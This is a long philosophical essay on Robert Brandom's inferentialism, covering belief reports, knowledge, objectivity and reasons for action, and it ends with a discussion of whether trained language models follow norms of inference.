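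Brandom was answering the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas (2000) called *Making It Explicit* a milestone, but objected that its interpreter is like a public judging a speaker, whereas a speaker normally addresses somebody and expects an answer. Brandom accepted this as a fair description on the whole, though he pointed out that his speakers do challenge one another and attribute commitments to each other. He admitted that he gives no special role to conversation that aims at a shared understanding, in which what one person believes de dicto comes to match what the other reports de re.

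Chloe could bring this about by telling her grandmother where the road goes. Her grandmother would then say herself that the tunnel is flooded, and each would know that the other agreed. People often talk to reach this kind of agreement, and Habermas is right that Brandom neglects it. Still, Chloe could have learned about the flood by overhearing her grandmother on the telephone, so the onlooker's position may be enough for learning from people, even if talking with them requires more.

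### Saying that someone knows

If Ben says that Ana *knows* the bridge is closed, he attributes to her both a commitment to that claim and an entitlement to it, and he endorses the claim himself. These match the traditional conditions for knowledge, which are belief, justification and truth. The third differs in kind from the other two because in endorsing the claim, Ben is saying something about the bridge rather than describing Ana.

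At the start of the conversation in the street, Ben and Chloe both counted Ana as entitled to her claim. Ben could say that she knew the bridge was closed. Chloe had just walked across it, so she could say only that Ana believed, with good reason, that it was closed.

Brandom is analysing what a speaker does when she calls a belief knowledge. Whether she is right to say that Ana knows depends on Ana and the bridge, not on who is speaking. If Ben said that Ana knew and Chloe said that she didn't, they would be contradicting each other, and they could find out who was right by going to look at the bridge.

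A better objection comes from Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Suppose that at four o'clock a man looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so it shows the right time. A passer-by who knows the clock is broken attributes to him a commitment to its being four. She counts him as entitled to that commitment because he had no reason to distrust the clock, and she agrees about the time. This meets all three conditions of the analysis, yet she would not say that he knows the time.

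Brandom could answer by making the second part stricter. To count the man as knowing, the passer-by must be willing to rely on the way he reached his claim, and nobody who knows that a clock has stopped will rely on it. The tick beside Ana's claim in Chloe's record showed only that Ana had been reasonable. If this is the answer, "entitlement" has two standards. A believer meets the weaker one if she did well with the information she had. She meets the stricter one, which knowledge requires, if the scorekeeper would rely on the way she reached her claim.

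### A reliable observer among false barns

The second standard also helps with observers who cannot justify what they say, such as the expert on Toltec potsherds. Her colleagues can count her verdict as knowledge if they accept the inference from "She says it's Toltec" to "It's Toltec". For Brandom, to consider someone reliable is to endorse this kind of inference.

Reliabilists, who explain knowledge by the reliability of the process that produced a belief, draw a more radical conclusion from cases like hers. If she can know without having reasons, they say, then perhaps knowledge never needed reasons, and reliability, an ordinary fact about the world, can replace them. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom accepts the example but rejects the conclusion. He argues that an expert without reasons can have knowledge because she belongs to a community in which people do give reasons. If nobody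 in a community ever gave reasons, its members would produce reliable signals, as thermometers do, but they would have no beliefs.

He also doubts that reliability is an ordinary fact, and supports this with a case Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976. A man driving through the country sees a barn in good light and says, "That's a barn." He is right, but he doesn't know that the county is full of papier-mâché façades that look like barns from the road, and that he happens to have looked at the only real one. Most philosophers say that he doesn't know it is a barn, although his perception worked normally. Goldman concluded that whether a person knows something can depend on their surroundings.

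Brandom asks how much of the surroundings should count when we judge the driver's reliability. Suppose the county contains 999 façades and one real barn, while the rest of the state contains 99,000 real barns and no façades. The driver calls everything that looks like a barn a barn. He would be right about one in a thousand within the county, but about 99% within the state as a whole. If the neighbouring states are full of façades, he becomes unreliable again when we count those too. All of these assessments are correct, and no fact about the driver or the barn determines which to use. Brandom concludes that reliability depends on which inferences a scorekeeper is prepared to endorse. For example, a scorekeeper who knows about the façades will not take the driver's word that the next thing he points to is a barn.

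A reliabilist can reply that what matters is whether the driver could easily have been wrong, not how frequently such beliefs are true. He could easily have been wrong, because there was a façade round the next bend. This is a good reason to look at the county and not the state. But how easily he could have been wrong depends on what we hold fixed. If he had driven out to see this particular barn because his grandfather built it, he was never likely to be looking at a façade. Brandom seems right that someone has to choose what to compare the case with, but it does not follow that all choices are equally good or that social practice determines which ones are good.

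### When the believer's own words are no guide

A de dicto report should use terms that the believer would accept. Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) shows how hard this can be. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears wonderful things about London, and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to a shabby part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and says "London is not pretty". He never realises that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. If people believe what they sincerely say, and a correct translation preserves what they said, then Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Yet he reasons carefully, and logic alone would not reveal his mistake.

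The de re reports of Pierre's beliefs are not puzzling. He believes of London both that it is pretty and that it is not, and anyone might be in his position. The defence lawyer would be if he had read about a notorious perjurer and didn't realise that the man was his own witness. The de dicto reports of the lawyer's beliefs show why he is not being illogical, because "the perjurer" and "my witness" are different terms for him. But the de dicto reports of Pierre's beliefs contradict each other too.

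Kripke uses a second case to show that the puzzle about Pierre does not depend on translation, so we can't solve it by leaving the name in French and saying that Pierre believes that *Londres* is pretty. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski, and later of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. They were the same man, but Peter assumes they were different people because he doubts that politicians have any gift for music. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" in one conversation and rejects it in another, though both conversations are in English.

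Brandom can draw here on the comparison in *Making It Explicit* between using a name and using a pronoun. "He" refers to whomever an earlier expression referred to, and a use of "Paderewski" likewise takes its reference from earlier uses, so the uses form a chain. Peter has two chains that he does not connect, while a historian has only one. To report his belief de dicto, the historian must specify which of his chains she means, for instance by saying that Peter believes that Paderewski *the pianist* had musical talent. If someone asks whether Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent, neither "yes" nor "no" is an adequate answer, because the question doesn't specify a chain. Peter would be irrational if he accepted and rejected the same claim within a single chain, but he has not done that.

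This diagnosis seems right, but it makes de dicto reports less pure than they looked in the courtroom example. The historian's word "Paderewski" belongs to a single chain, so she needs an extra phrase to distinguish Peter's two chains. Such a phrase may not be enough, since, as Kripke points out, Pierre may associate the same descriptions with both names for London. She can always fall back on "the man Peter heard about at the concert", but this picks out a chain by its history, which Peter might have forgotten, so it describes the chain in her terms rather than his.

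Tyler Burge described another kind of trouble in 1979. A patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but it is still natural to report that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, saying the same words in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains like his. There he would be talking about some other condition. Burge concluded that what a person believes depends partly on how people around him use words, a view called social externalism.

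Someone who distinguishes the two kinds of report might answer that the patient's belief is the same in both communities and only the reporters differ. Perhaps the doctor who says "arthritis" is using her own concept, just as the prosecutor used her own description of the witness. Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, finds that Brandom's theory of reports offers a new response to Burge when taken alone, but not when combined with Brandom's other views about inferential role and scorekeeping. This is unsurprising, because Brandom holds that a person who uses a public word is answerable for what it commits him to, however little of that he understands. The patient's own doctor can therefore hold him to the claim that something is wrong with a joint.

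### What is so and what people take to be so

The prosecutor's de re report relies on a distinction between what the defence lawyer takes to be true and what is true. The defence lawyer can draw the same distinction about the prosecutor. Brandom's account of objectivity begins from the fact that every scorekeeper draws this distinction about everyone she keeps score on.

Ana can also distinguish what she used to believe from what is true. This is harder with her present beliefs, because as soon as she recognises that one is mistaken, she no longer holds it. If she said "The bridge is open, but I don't believe it is", Ben would not know what to make of her. Yet the sentence could be true, and if it were, Ben could correctly say that the bridge is open but Ana doesn't believe it is. So she can accept that some of her present beliefs are false, though she can't say which.

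Brandom thinks that scorekeepers share a distinction between being right and seeming right, even if they disagree about where it falls. Nobody's view of where it falls is privileged, including the community's, so a whole community can be wrong. If everyone in town considers the bridge sound but there is a crack inside one of its piers, they are all mistaken, and a visiting engineer who said so would not have misunderstood the word "sound". Some philosophers have instead explained being correct as being what the community would accept, which implies that a whole community cannot be wrong.

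Facts about customs such as greetings are different because they are facts about what people treat as correct. Brandom says that facts about norms do not in general come before our practices, whereas other facts often do. For example, there were facts before anyone could make a claim.

The obvious objection is that this produces only more opinions. When the engineer distinguishes what the town believes from what is so, her version of what is so is just what she believes. Another engineer may disagree with her and make the same distinction the other way round. However many scorekeepers we add, each with two sets of books, the books will contain only people's views of the facts. Habermas ended his summary of the book doubting that it had explained objectivity. He also worried that Brandom's world of ready-made facts leaves people with nothing to do except receive them, and that it treats concepts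 as things people find when people actually make them.

Brandom says he uses the practice of holding one another answerable to explain what it is to treat a claim as answerable to the facts, rather than using facts to explain how people come to be answerable for what they say. On his account, a fact is just a true claim, where "claim" means what someone could claim, not the act of claiming it, and facts have authority over our claims because we give them that authority. He suspects that Habermas read him as introducing facts to supply an objectivity that social practice had failed to supply.

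People can give something the authority to settle a question without controlling the result, as they do whenever they toss a coin. If Ana and Ben toss a coin to decide who drives, its authority comes entirely from them, but neither chooses how it lands.

Perception and action keep the exchange from being one opinion against another. Ana cannot decide what she will see when she reaches the bridge. If she expects it to be open and finds a barrier, she has two incompatible commitments, and she got the second from seeing the barrier rather than from a neighbour. Brandom also uses this point to answer the charge of passivity, since to find out how things already were, people have to work out what their claims imply and then act to test it.

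The same process can correct a community's concepts. In one of Brandom's examples, people apply the word "acid" to anything that tastes sour, and infer that an acid will turn litmus paper red. Then they find a sour liquid that turns it blue. By their own standards, they must give something up. They might stop treating a sour taste as enough to make something an acid, or stop expecting every acid to turn litmus red. Brandom sees no sharp line between learning something about acids and improving the concept of an acid. He therefore thinks a whole community can be mistaken about what follows from its own words.

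This last claim is the hardest to combine with the rest of his theory. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms* (2022), argues that Brandom secures only a weak kind of objectivity, and that even this conflicts with his view that people's attitudes create norms. If attitudes create the norms for using a word, it is hard to see how everyone's attitudes could be wrong about them. The coin example suggests an answer for the truth of claims: people make Ana answerable to the state of the bridge, and that state determines whether her claim is true. But Ana and Ben settled before the toss what heads would mean, whereas nobody settled in advance what "acid" rules out. If the whole community can be wrong about what it rules out, something besides the community's attitudes must have settled it. Brandom can say that the acids themselves did, but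 he then has to explain how people's attitudes picked out acids rather than some other collection of liquids that fits everything they had said and done so far. This is Hattiangadi's problem about "blue" and "grue" again, and keeping two sets of books does not solve it.

The complaint about opinions is weaker than this one. A scorekeeper can compare everyone's beliefs with the facts only by relying on her own beliefs, but that is true on any theory. A philosopher who defines truth as correspondence with reality must also use her own beliefs to say which claims correspond. The engineer can be right about the crack without a standpoint outside her own beliefs, and she can persuade the town by taking people to see it. Brandom grants that there is plenty of room to dispute whether he has constructed enough objectivity, and he mentions the concepts of mature natural science as a case where one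 might want more.

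## Attributing reasons for action from conduct and social role

When Ben saw Ana about to drive over the bridge, he concluded that she believed it was open, although she hadn't mentioned it since the morning. People show what they believe through their actions as well as their remarks. But Ben couldn't work out why she was making the trip from her beliefs about the bridge.

### From what someone does to why

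An observer first decides what the person is doing. Ana is driving to the shops, burning petrol and wearing down her tyres, all with the same movements, but she intends only the first. Following Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, Brandom holds that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. A description can qualify by being the conclusion of reasoning that explains why the person acted. Ana may be out of milk, so Ben can easily think of reasoning that ends in her driving to the shops, but not of any that ends in her wearing down her tyres.

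Ben then attributes a practical commitment to Ana, a commitment to do something. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom (1998) uses "shall" to acknowledge such a commitment and "will" to make a prediction. "I shall drive to the shops" states an intention, while "I will end up at the shops, knowing me" states a belief about the future. Practical commitments depend on claims, because Ana can't intend to reach the shops without some grasp of what would have to be true for her to succeed.

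Brandom calls an intention a commitment, but he says it resembles a claim more than a promise. Ana doesn't owe the trip to anyone in particular, and she can change her mind with essentially no penalty. This fits awkwardly with his view that attributing a commitment means, at least to begin with, being ready to impose a sanction. But as long as Ana keeps the intention, Ben can criticise her for refusing to do what the trip requires, or for also intending to spend the afternoon at home.

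Finally, Ben looks for premises that would entitle Ana to her practical commitment. There may not be any, because people can intend things without a reason just as they can believe things without justification. Brandom disagrees here with Davidson, who wrote that anyone who acts with an intention acts for a reason. If Ana takes the river road on a whim, she acts intentionally but without a reason. If she knows that the river road is the quickest, she has a reason to take it, even if she didn't think about that when she set off. She acts *for* that reason only if it led her to choose the road. Whims must be the exception, though, because Brandom thinks we attribute practical commitments only to those whose conduct mostly makes sense.

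### Umbrellas, neckties and gossip

Brandom uses three examples to show that the premises can entitle people to act in different ways.

| Reasoning | Who has the reason | A sentence that states the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Only my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it. | Anyone who prefers to stay dry | "I want to stay dry." |
| I'm a bank employee on my way to work, so I shall wear a necktie. | Any employee of the bank | "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties." |
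| Repeating this gossip would hurt someone and achieve nothing, so I shall keep quiet. | Anyone | "One ought not to harm anyone to no purpose." |

A scorekeeper who accepts the umbrella reasoning for Ana will accept similar reasoning for her in other situations. If only the awning will keep her dry, she has a reason to stand under it, and if only the car will, she has a reason to stay in it. Someone who enjoys getting wet has none of these reasons. For Brandom, accepting all these inferences for Ana amounts to attributing to her a preference for staying dry.

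The necktie reasoning depends on what job the scorekeeper thinks the person has, not on what the person wants or believes. If a bank has moved a man to a post that requires a tie, and he hasn't yet opened the letter telling him so, he already has a reason to wear one but doesn't know it. This assumes that the bank's rule binds him, which depends on how people there hold one another to it. The gossip reasoning doesn't depend on the person's wants, beliefs or job, so a scorekeeper who accepts it for one person accepts it for everyone.

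A role usually brings several norms with it. Canale (2025), in *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning*, reads the sentence about neckties as also expressing that bank employees may comb their hair for work and may not wear clown costumes. Brandom attributes this permission and this prohibition to other norms of the same job. Brandom's account seems better, because a bank could drop its rule about ties and still forbid clown costumes.

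### What "want" and "ought" are for

In Davidson's account, a reason for acting pairs a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire. On this view, the umbrella reasoning omits the premise "I want to stay dry", and the other two examples omit premises about what people are obliged or ought to do. Brandom denies that anything is missing. He compares "It's raining, so I shall open my umbrella" with "It's raining, so the streets will be wet", and regards both as good material inferences.

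Davidson's followers can point out that the first inference fails if the speaker doesn't want to stay dry. Brandom replies that it fails if she has a *contrary* desire, such as Gene Kelly's desire to sing and dance in the rain. As with the struck match, adding a premise can defeat the inference even though the speaker was not relying on that premise being false.

According to Brandom, when Ana says "I want to stay dry", she states openly which practical inferences she endorses. On his account, "is obliged" and "ought" do the same for the other patterns of practical inference, and "if" does it for inferences from claims to claims, so he counts all these words as logical vocabulary in a broad sense. He also accuses Davidson of arguing in a circle, because Davidson later explained intentions as judgments that an act is desirable or ought to be done, but did not explain what "desirable" and "ought"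 mean.

The Gene Kelly example is less decisive than it looks. Suppose Ana doesn't mind whether she gets wet. She has no contrary desire, yet the rain gives her no reason to open her umbrella. Brandom can reply that most people prefer to stay dry, that we may assume this until we learn otherwise, and that Ana's indifference is therefore another fact that defeats the inference. But many preferences are not common enough to assume. "Only leaving now will get me to the stamp auction, so I shall leave now" makes no sense to an observer who doesn't know that the speaker collects stamps. The observer has to learn this about the speaker, whether or not we call it a premise.

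### What moves people to act

Followers of David Hume hold that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Canale sets out a related argument for tying reasons to motives. Reasons must be able to explain actions, at least in suitable circumstances, and only desires and similar states seem able to explain them. So if nothing could ever motivate a person to do something, it is implausible that she has a reason to do it.

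If two clerks have the same job and both know that the bank requires ties, but only one wears one, something else must explain the difference. A Humean will say that only one of them wants to follow the rule, or to avoid the trouble of breaking it. Brandom can say that only one of them acknowledges a commitment to wear a tie, and that acknowledging a practical commitment tends to cause the act. The Humean can answer that a steady tendency to go from "I'm due at work" to putting on a tie is just what she means by a desire. She doesn't need to claim that the clerk thinks about his desires or uses them as premises, because a desire can explain his reasoning without being part of it.

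If she puts it this way, she and Brandom hardly disagree about why the first clerk wears a tie, but they still disagree about whether the second clerk, who doesn't care about the rule, has a reason to wear one. Brandom thinks the clerk's job gives him a reason. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that we still say someone "should" follow a rule of etiquette after learning that he doesn't care about etiquette, even though the rule may give him no reason to act. A Humean can likewise say that the second clerk should wear a tie even if the rule gives him no reason to.

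The second clerk's colleagues can at least hold him to the rule, since he took the job and accepts the pay. But a Humean can trace this to his desires too, because he presumably wanted the job. The gossip example is a better test, because Brandom's scorekeeper attributes a reason to keep quiet even to someone who has no wish to spare others harm. The scorekeeper may be right that this is a good reason, but her attributing it doesn't show that the gossip has any motive to act on it. Brandom has shown that people can attribute reasons without first attributing desires, which is a substantial point against Davidson. A Humean can still hold that nobody acts without some desire, provided "desire" covers every tendency to act on a belief.

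Brandom complains that Humeans treat every reason as depending on a desire, like opening an umbrella to stay dry, and that Kantians treat every reason as binding whatever one wants, like not repeating harmful gossip. Joseph Heath keeps more of the Humean picture than Brandom does. He begins with beliefs and desires and adds norms that constrain how people act on them (Swindal 2013, *Norms and Causes*). One reason to add norms is that people who only pursue their own goals run into collective action problems. For example, every clerk at a bank might want it to look respectable but prefer that the others wear the ties. On Heath's approach, an observer can attribute to a clerk both a desire to be comfortable and a norm that limits how the clerk acts on it.

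### A clerk on a hot day

Felix works at a bank counter. One day it is 34 degrees, the air conditioning is broken, and he is wearing a tie. Two colleagues notice the tie. Ruth has worked at the counter for years and knows the dress code. Karl moved to the counter on Monday from the computer department, where nobody wears a tie, and he hasn't heard of the code. They both know that the area manager is due that afternoon.

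They describe the act in the same way. Felix has loosened his tie twice and tightened it again, so he is wearing it on purpose. They both attribute to him a practical commitment to keep it on, and both regard the heat as a good reason to take it off. But they disagree about what entitles him to keep it on:

- Karl reasons that only looking smart will impress the area manager, so Felix must want a promotion.
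- Ruth reasons that Felix is a counter clerk at work, and counter clerks wear ties.

Karl has attributed a preference, so he expects it to affect what Felix does elsewhere. He would not be surprised if Felix offered to write the quarterly report. If the manager cancelled, Karl would expect Felix to take the tie off. Ruth expects Felix to keep wearing the tie no matter who visits, and she expects other counter clerks to wear one too. She thinks even Karl has had a reason to wear a tie since Monday, although he doesn't know it.

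At noon the manager cancels, and Felix keeps his tie on. Karl asks him why, and Felix says, "It's the dress code." Karl then stops attributing the ambition to him, because he no longer needs it to explain the tie. Karl had gone wrong because he didn't know about the bank's dress code, and he could have studied Felix's character for weeks without learning of it.

Ruth didn't need to know much about Felix's character. Andrews (2015), in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, points out that people can understand one another through personality traits, habits and social practices as well as beliefs and desires. But Ruth's explanation works well partly because most clerks want to keep their jobs. If Felix had resigned and this were his last day, she would want to know how much he cared about the rule before predicting what he would wear.

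Ruth could also be right about what entitles Felix to wear the tie and wrong about why he wears it. Suppose he wears a tie every day because his father did, and told Karl about the dress code only to end the conversation. The code still gives him a reason, but he isn't acting for that reason. Davidson insisted on this distinction in 1963, and thought a reason someone acts for must be a cause of the act. Brandom agrees. Ruth might discover her mistake if the bank suspended the code for the summer and Felix kept wearing his tie. A scorekeeper who records only what Felix is committed and entitled to would miss the difference, as she would with the prejudiced juror who recites good evidence.

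### Knowing better and doing otherwise

Chloe says, "I should phone my grandmother tonight," and then spends the evening watching television. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Brandom explains it by the difference between "should" and "shall". People use "should" to attribute practical commitments, usually to others, and "shall" to acknowledge their own. Chloe has attributed a commitment to herself much as someone else might, but this hasn't affected her conduct as acknowledging it normally would.

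This complicates Brandom's view, as Fossen describes it, that acknowledging a commitment just means attributing it to oneself. Chloe does attribute the commitment to herself, but to acknowledge a practical commitment in the full sense, she must also tend to act on it. In that case, saying that she didn't phone because she hadn't acknowledged the commitment explains very little. A Humean can say that she wanted to watch television more than she wanted to phone. Brandom could accept that explanation and add that the "should" explains why not phoning counts as a failure.

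An observer can't tell just from what Chloe did that evening that her will was weak. She may have changed her mind, or never have meant what she said. If she set an alarm for seven, looked guilty when it rang and apologised to her grandmother the next day, weakness of will is the best explanation. If she cheerfully forgot about it, she was probably just saying what granddaughters are expected to say.

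Rowland Stout objects to how Brandom connects reasons with conduct. In Brandom's account, a person acknowledges a commitment and then responds to this acknowledgement by acting. Stout argues in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you* that this puts all the reasoning before the act. The act would then be only an effect of something rational, although acting is supposed to be a way of rationally changing the world. Brandom could reply that people respond to their acknowledgements in a special, rational way, but he would still need to explain what was special about it. Stout proposes instead that a rational agent's behaviour is directly sensitive to rules, so that it changes when the rules change. He thinks such an agent does acknowledge the rules, but that we can say so because of how she behaves, not because she takes a separate step of acknowledging them.

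Brandom can partly answer this, because he allows that performing an act can itself be the acknowledgement. Ana, for example, brakes for a dog without first forming an intention to brake. But this answer brings him closer to Stout, because in such cases no attitude comes between the reason and the act. The two-stage account works better for plans made in advance, such as Chloe's phone call.

### Accidents and mistakes

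In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom describes a hunter, Nicole, who shoots a cow that she mistook for a deer. She wanted to shoot a deer, and she believed that the animal in front of her was a deer. This de dicto report of her reasons explains what she was trying to do. To explain to the farmer why his cow is dead, someone has to add the de re report that Nicole believed *of the cow* that it was a deer.

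De re reports can explain what people end up doing, but only with help from de dicto ones. Suppose Nicole had patted the same cow that morning and didn't realise that it had wandered into the wood. She would then also believe of that cow that it is *not* a deer, and anyone who had only this second report would expect her not to shoot. Both reports are true, so to tell which belief led to the shot, the reporter needs a de dicto report of how Nicole was thinking of the animal when she fired.

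If Nicole had aimed at a real deer and the cow had stepped in front of it, she would not have misidentified either animal. She would have had a reason for shooting, though not for shooting the cow. If she had tripped and the gun had gone off, she would have had no practical commitment to fire, and it would make no sense to look for her reason for firing, though the farmer could still ask why she was carrying a loaded gun.

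### Living up to what others attribute

Ruth and Karl were trying to find out why Felix wore a tie. Many philosophers think people attribute beliefs and desires mainly for purposes like this, to explain and predict behaviour. The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks they do it mainly to regulate one another, which she compares to chess in *Mind-making practices* (McGeer 2015). If a player moves his rook diagonally, his opponent tells him he can't do that, rather than working out a new theory of how he moves rooks. Similarly, someone who says "How could you believe that, after everything you've read?" is asking the other person to justify the belief or give it up.

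The norms people enforce in this way cover what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do given both. Some apply only in one culture or to people in one role. People who have learned these norms and try to follow them become easier for others to understand. McGeer therefore regards successful prediction as a benefit of the practice, not its main purpose. Ruth could predict what Felix would wear because people at the bank hold clerks to the dress code. If he had arrived without a tie, she would have told him to put one on rather than change her mind about what clerks do.

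McGeer extends this to what people say about themselves. If Ben asks Chloe whether she really wants to visit her grandmother, Chloe thinks about her grandmother and the journey, and in doing so makes up her mind. She speaks with authority because she is deciding what she wants rather than observing her own mind. McGeer also suggests that values are desires people think they ought to have and try to live by. If Chloe tells Ben that family matters to her, he can hold her to that and she can try to live up to it. De Bruin examines how far this idea of self-regulation fits with the claim that people shape one another's minds.

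Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this process mindshaping. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, he holds that without it, people's minds could differ in indefinitely many ways, and nobody could work through all the possibilities in time to predict what someone would do. Mindshaping makes prediction manageable by making the members of a group more alike. To explain how people come to read minds, mindshaping must shape minds and not merely behaviour, and it must not depend on mindreading. McGeer, in *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, adds that adults still need social support for these skills.

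McGeer offers two main pieces of evidence. People have trouble understanding gestures and conduct in cultures very different from their own, even though everyone involved is competent at home. Researchers have long studied the difficulty autistic people have in understanding others, but non-autistic people have just as much difficulty understanding autistic people. McGeer argues that if attributing mental states were a general method of explanation, non-autistic people should be able to apply it to autistic people. In her view, both sides have difficulty because they regulate themselves by different norms.

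The mutual difficulty is evidence against the idea that only one side has a deficit, but it doesn't favour McGeer over all her opponents. Some of them think we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place. This method should also fail in both directions when two people are very different, whether or not anyone has shaped their minds. To support mindshaping in particular, we would need evidence that correcting people, or telling them what they think and want, makes them easier to predict.

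People also predict the behaviour of animals, which nobody has trained in human norms. McGeer replies, following Daniel Dennett, that any creature that can survive by behaving flexibly must do roughly what is reasonable given its needs and surroundings. A squirrel that runs from a dog fits the norms without knowing about them. Fernández Castro, in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, assesses views like McGeer's against objections first raised to Dennett. One worry for both McGeer and Dennett is that people can often predict unreasonable beliefs and behaviour too, such as a gambler's belief that his luck is about to change. McGeer can partly account for this because her norms extend well beyond rationality and include, for example, norms about when to expect jealousy or resentment.

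Zawidzki's requirement that mindshaping be independent of mindreading is harder to meet. Ruth can tell Felix to put on a tie without knowing anything about his mind, but she can't tell him that he is wrong to think the dress code has lapsed unless she knows he thinks so. Simple kinds of correction could have come before mindreading, both in childhood and in human history, but adults' arguments about reasons seem to need both mindshaping and mindreading. Peters (2018) accordingly treats the two as complementary in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*.

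If McGeer and Zawidzki are even partly right, a false attribution can become true because someone made it. Suppose Karl had never asked about the tie and had told everyone that Felix wanted a promotion. The manager might have started giving Felix more responsibility, and Felix might have begun to want the promotion. Such attributions can also do harm. McGeer points out that many shared norms about gender are counterproductive. If colleagues assume that a woman turns down late shifts because she puts her children first, they may stop offering her the work that would have given her a reason to stay late.

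## Whether a language model can follow norms of inference

People become easier to understand by correcting one another, and companies also use correction to build language models. Much of what the resulting models write reads like good reasoning. Philosophers who start from Brandom disagree about whether the models follow norms of inference or only behave as though they did.

### How developers train a model

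A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the longest stage of training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. According to Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, developers repeat this over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

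Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and usually on human feedback as well. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the usual method. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

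−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. If the preferred answer scores two points more than the other, the quantity is about 0.13, and if it scores two points less, about 2.13. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Another method uses the rankings to adjust the language model directly, without a reward model.

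### Can talking be built from simpler abilities?

In *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom asks whether the ability to use a language breaks down into abilities that creatures without language could have. Long division breaks down in a similar way, since someone who can multiply and subtract can do it by following a procedure. If artificial intelligence is possible in this sense, some procedure combines abilities that don't require language into the ability to make claims and give reasons.

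Brandom doubted that there was one, because of what people do when they learn something new. When Ana learns that the bridge is closed, she has to change her plans for the afternoon and leave nearly all her beliefs alone. Jerry Fodor illustrated the difficulty with an invented word. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody needs to keep track of this. But people can't ignore every odd relation between distant things, because closing the bridge also changes how far the bakery is from the nearest open crossing, and a delivery driver needs to know that.

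Anyone who can use a language can define endlessly many properties like being a fridgeon, and must be able to disregard most of them. A creature without language never has to, because it can't pick them out. Brandom concluded that the ability to disregard such properties is not among the simple abilities a programmer could start from, and he saw no reason to expect that a procedure could build it out of them. He left open the possibility of training, since a pupil can acquire an ability from a teacher who responds to her attempts even if nobody can write down the steps. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) applied his ideas to machines that learn from rewards.

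Models in use in 2026 handle many ordinary cases of updating without anyone listing what to ignore. Leighton gives an example in which a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. When the user says he meant Paris, Texas, the model drops the Louvre and describes the town's own Eiffel Tower, a replica with a cowboy hat. If Brandom's argument was a prediction about what computers could produce, it was too pessimistic.

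Brandom's argument was also about what using a language consists in, and the models are harder to assess on that point. A trained model runs by multiplying and adding numbers, operations that nobody would call using a language. If it really revises beliefs, then the ability to revise beliefs does break down into simpler abilities after all. Brandom could answer that the model learned what to ignore when revising beliefs from text by people who already knew, so its procedure depends on the ability it was supposed to explain. But children also learn this from people who already know. His answer concerns where the model's ability came from, and leaves open whether the model revises beliefs or only produces the text that someone who had revised their beliefs would write.

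### The case that models grasp inferences

Brandom defines grasping a concept as a practical ability to make the right connections between claims, and current models do well at this. A model asked about a vermilion swatch will usually answer that it is red, that it is coloured and that it can't be green all over. The parrot in Brandom's example can't make these connections.

The definition doesn't mention feeling, so something could apparently satisfy it without being sentient. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, cites Ryan Simonelli's proposal in "Sapience without sentience" (2026) that sapience can exist without sentience. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom to defend the possibility of artificial reasoners. He argues that any system able to offer reasons and demand them from others belongs in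 the space of reasons, however complex its neural network is.

Arai and Tsugawa find a closer match between Brandom's theory and the way language models work. Programmers built rules of logic into earlier systems, which had trouble with everyday inferences. Language models have no such built-in rules. A model infers "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" because of patterns in how people use the words, without the extra premise that all apples are fruit. It learns "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, if its training text contains both. It therefore does not distinguish truths of meaning from truths of fact, a distinction Brandom also rejects.

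This shows that a system can make material inferences without hidden logical premises, but not that it treats any inference as *correct*, which is what a critic doubts. A tendency to produce "fruit" after "apple" could be like the parrot's tendency to say "red", but connected with many more tendencies of the same kind. Arai and Tsugawa try to supply the missing norms with a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on human feedback. This departs from Brandom, who thinks a whole community can be wrong.

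### Patterns without norms

Sambrotta's commentary defends and extends the article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons". As Sambrotta presents it, the article applies to language models the argument that fitting a pattern differs from following a rule. Models' outputs conform to patterns of good inference, but the only norms they have mastered concern which tokens tend to follow which. Human feedback corrects models in a sense, but according to the article, developers who adjust a model do not treat it as having undertaken a commitment and being answerable for it, as an adult does when correcting a child. Sambrotta concludes that a model at best simulates understanding.

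*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a related argument about scorekeeping. On this account, models produce candidate moves and people decide what standing those moves have. The outputs lead people to update their records of who is committed to what, but the models keep no records. That last claim is open to doubt, because Ben's "You said it was closed" was enough to show that he was keeping score, and a model will often point out that a user has contradicted an earlier message. The critic must mean that the model's remark, unlike Ben's, isn't a reproach, which again raises the question of whether a model can follow norms.

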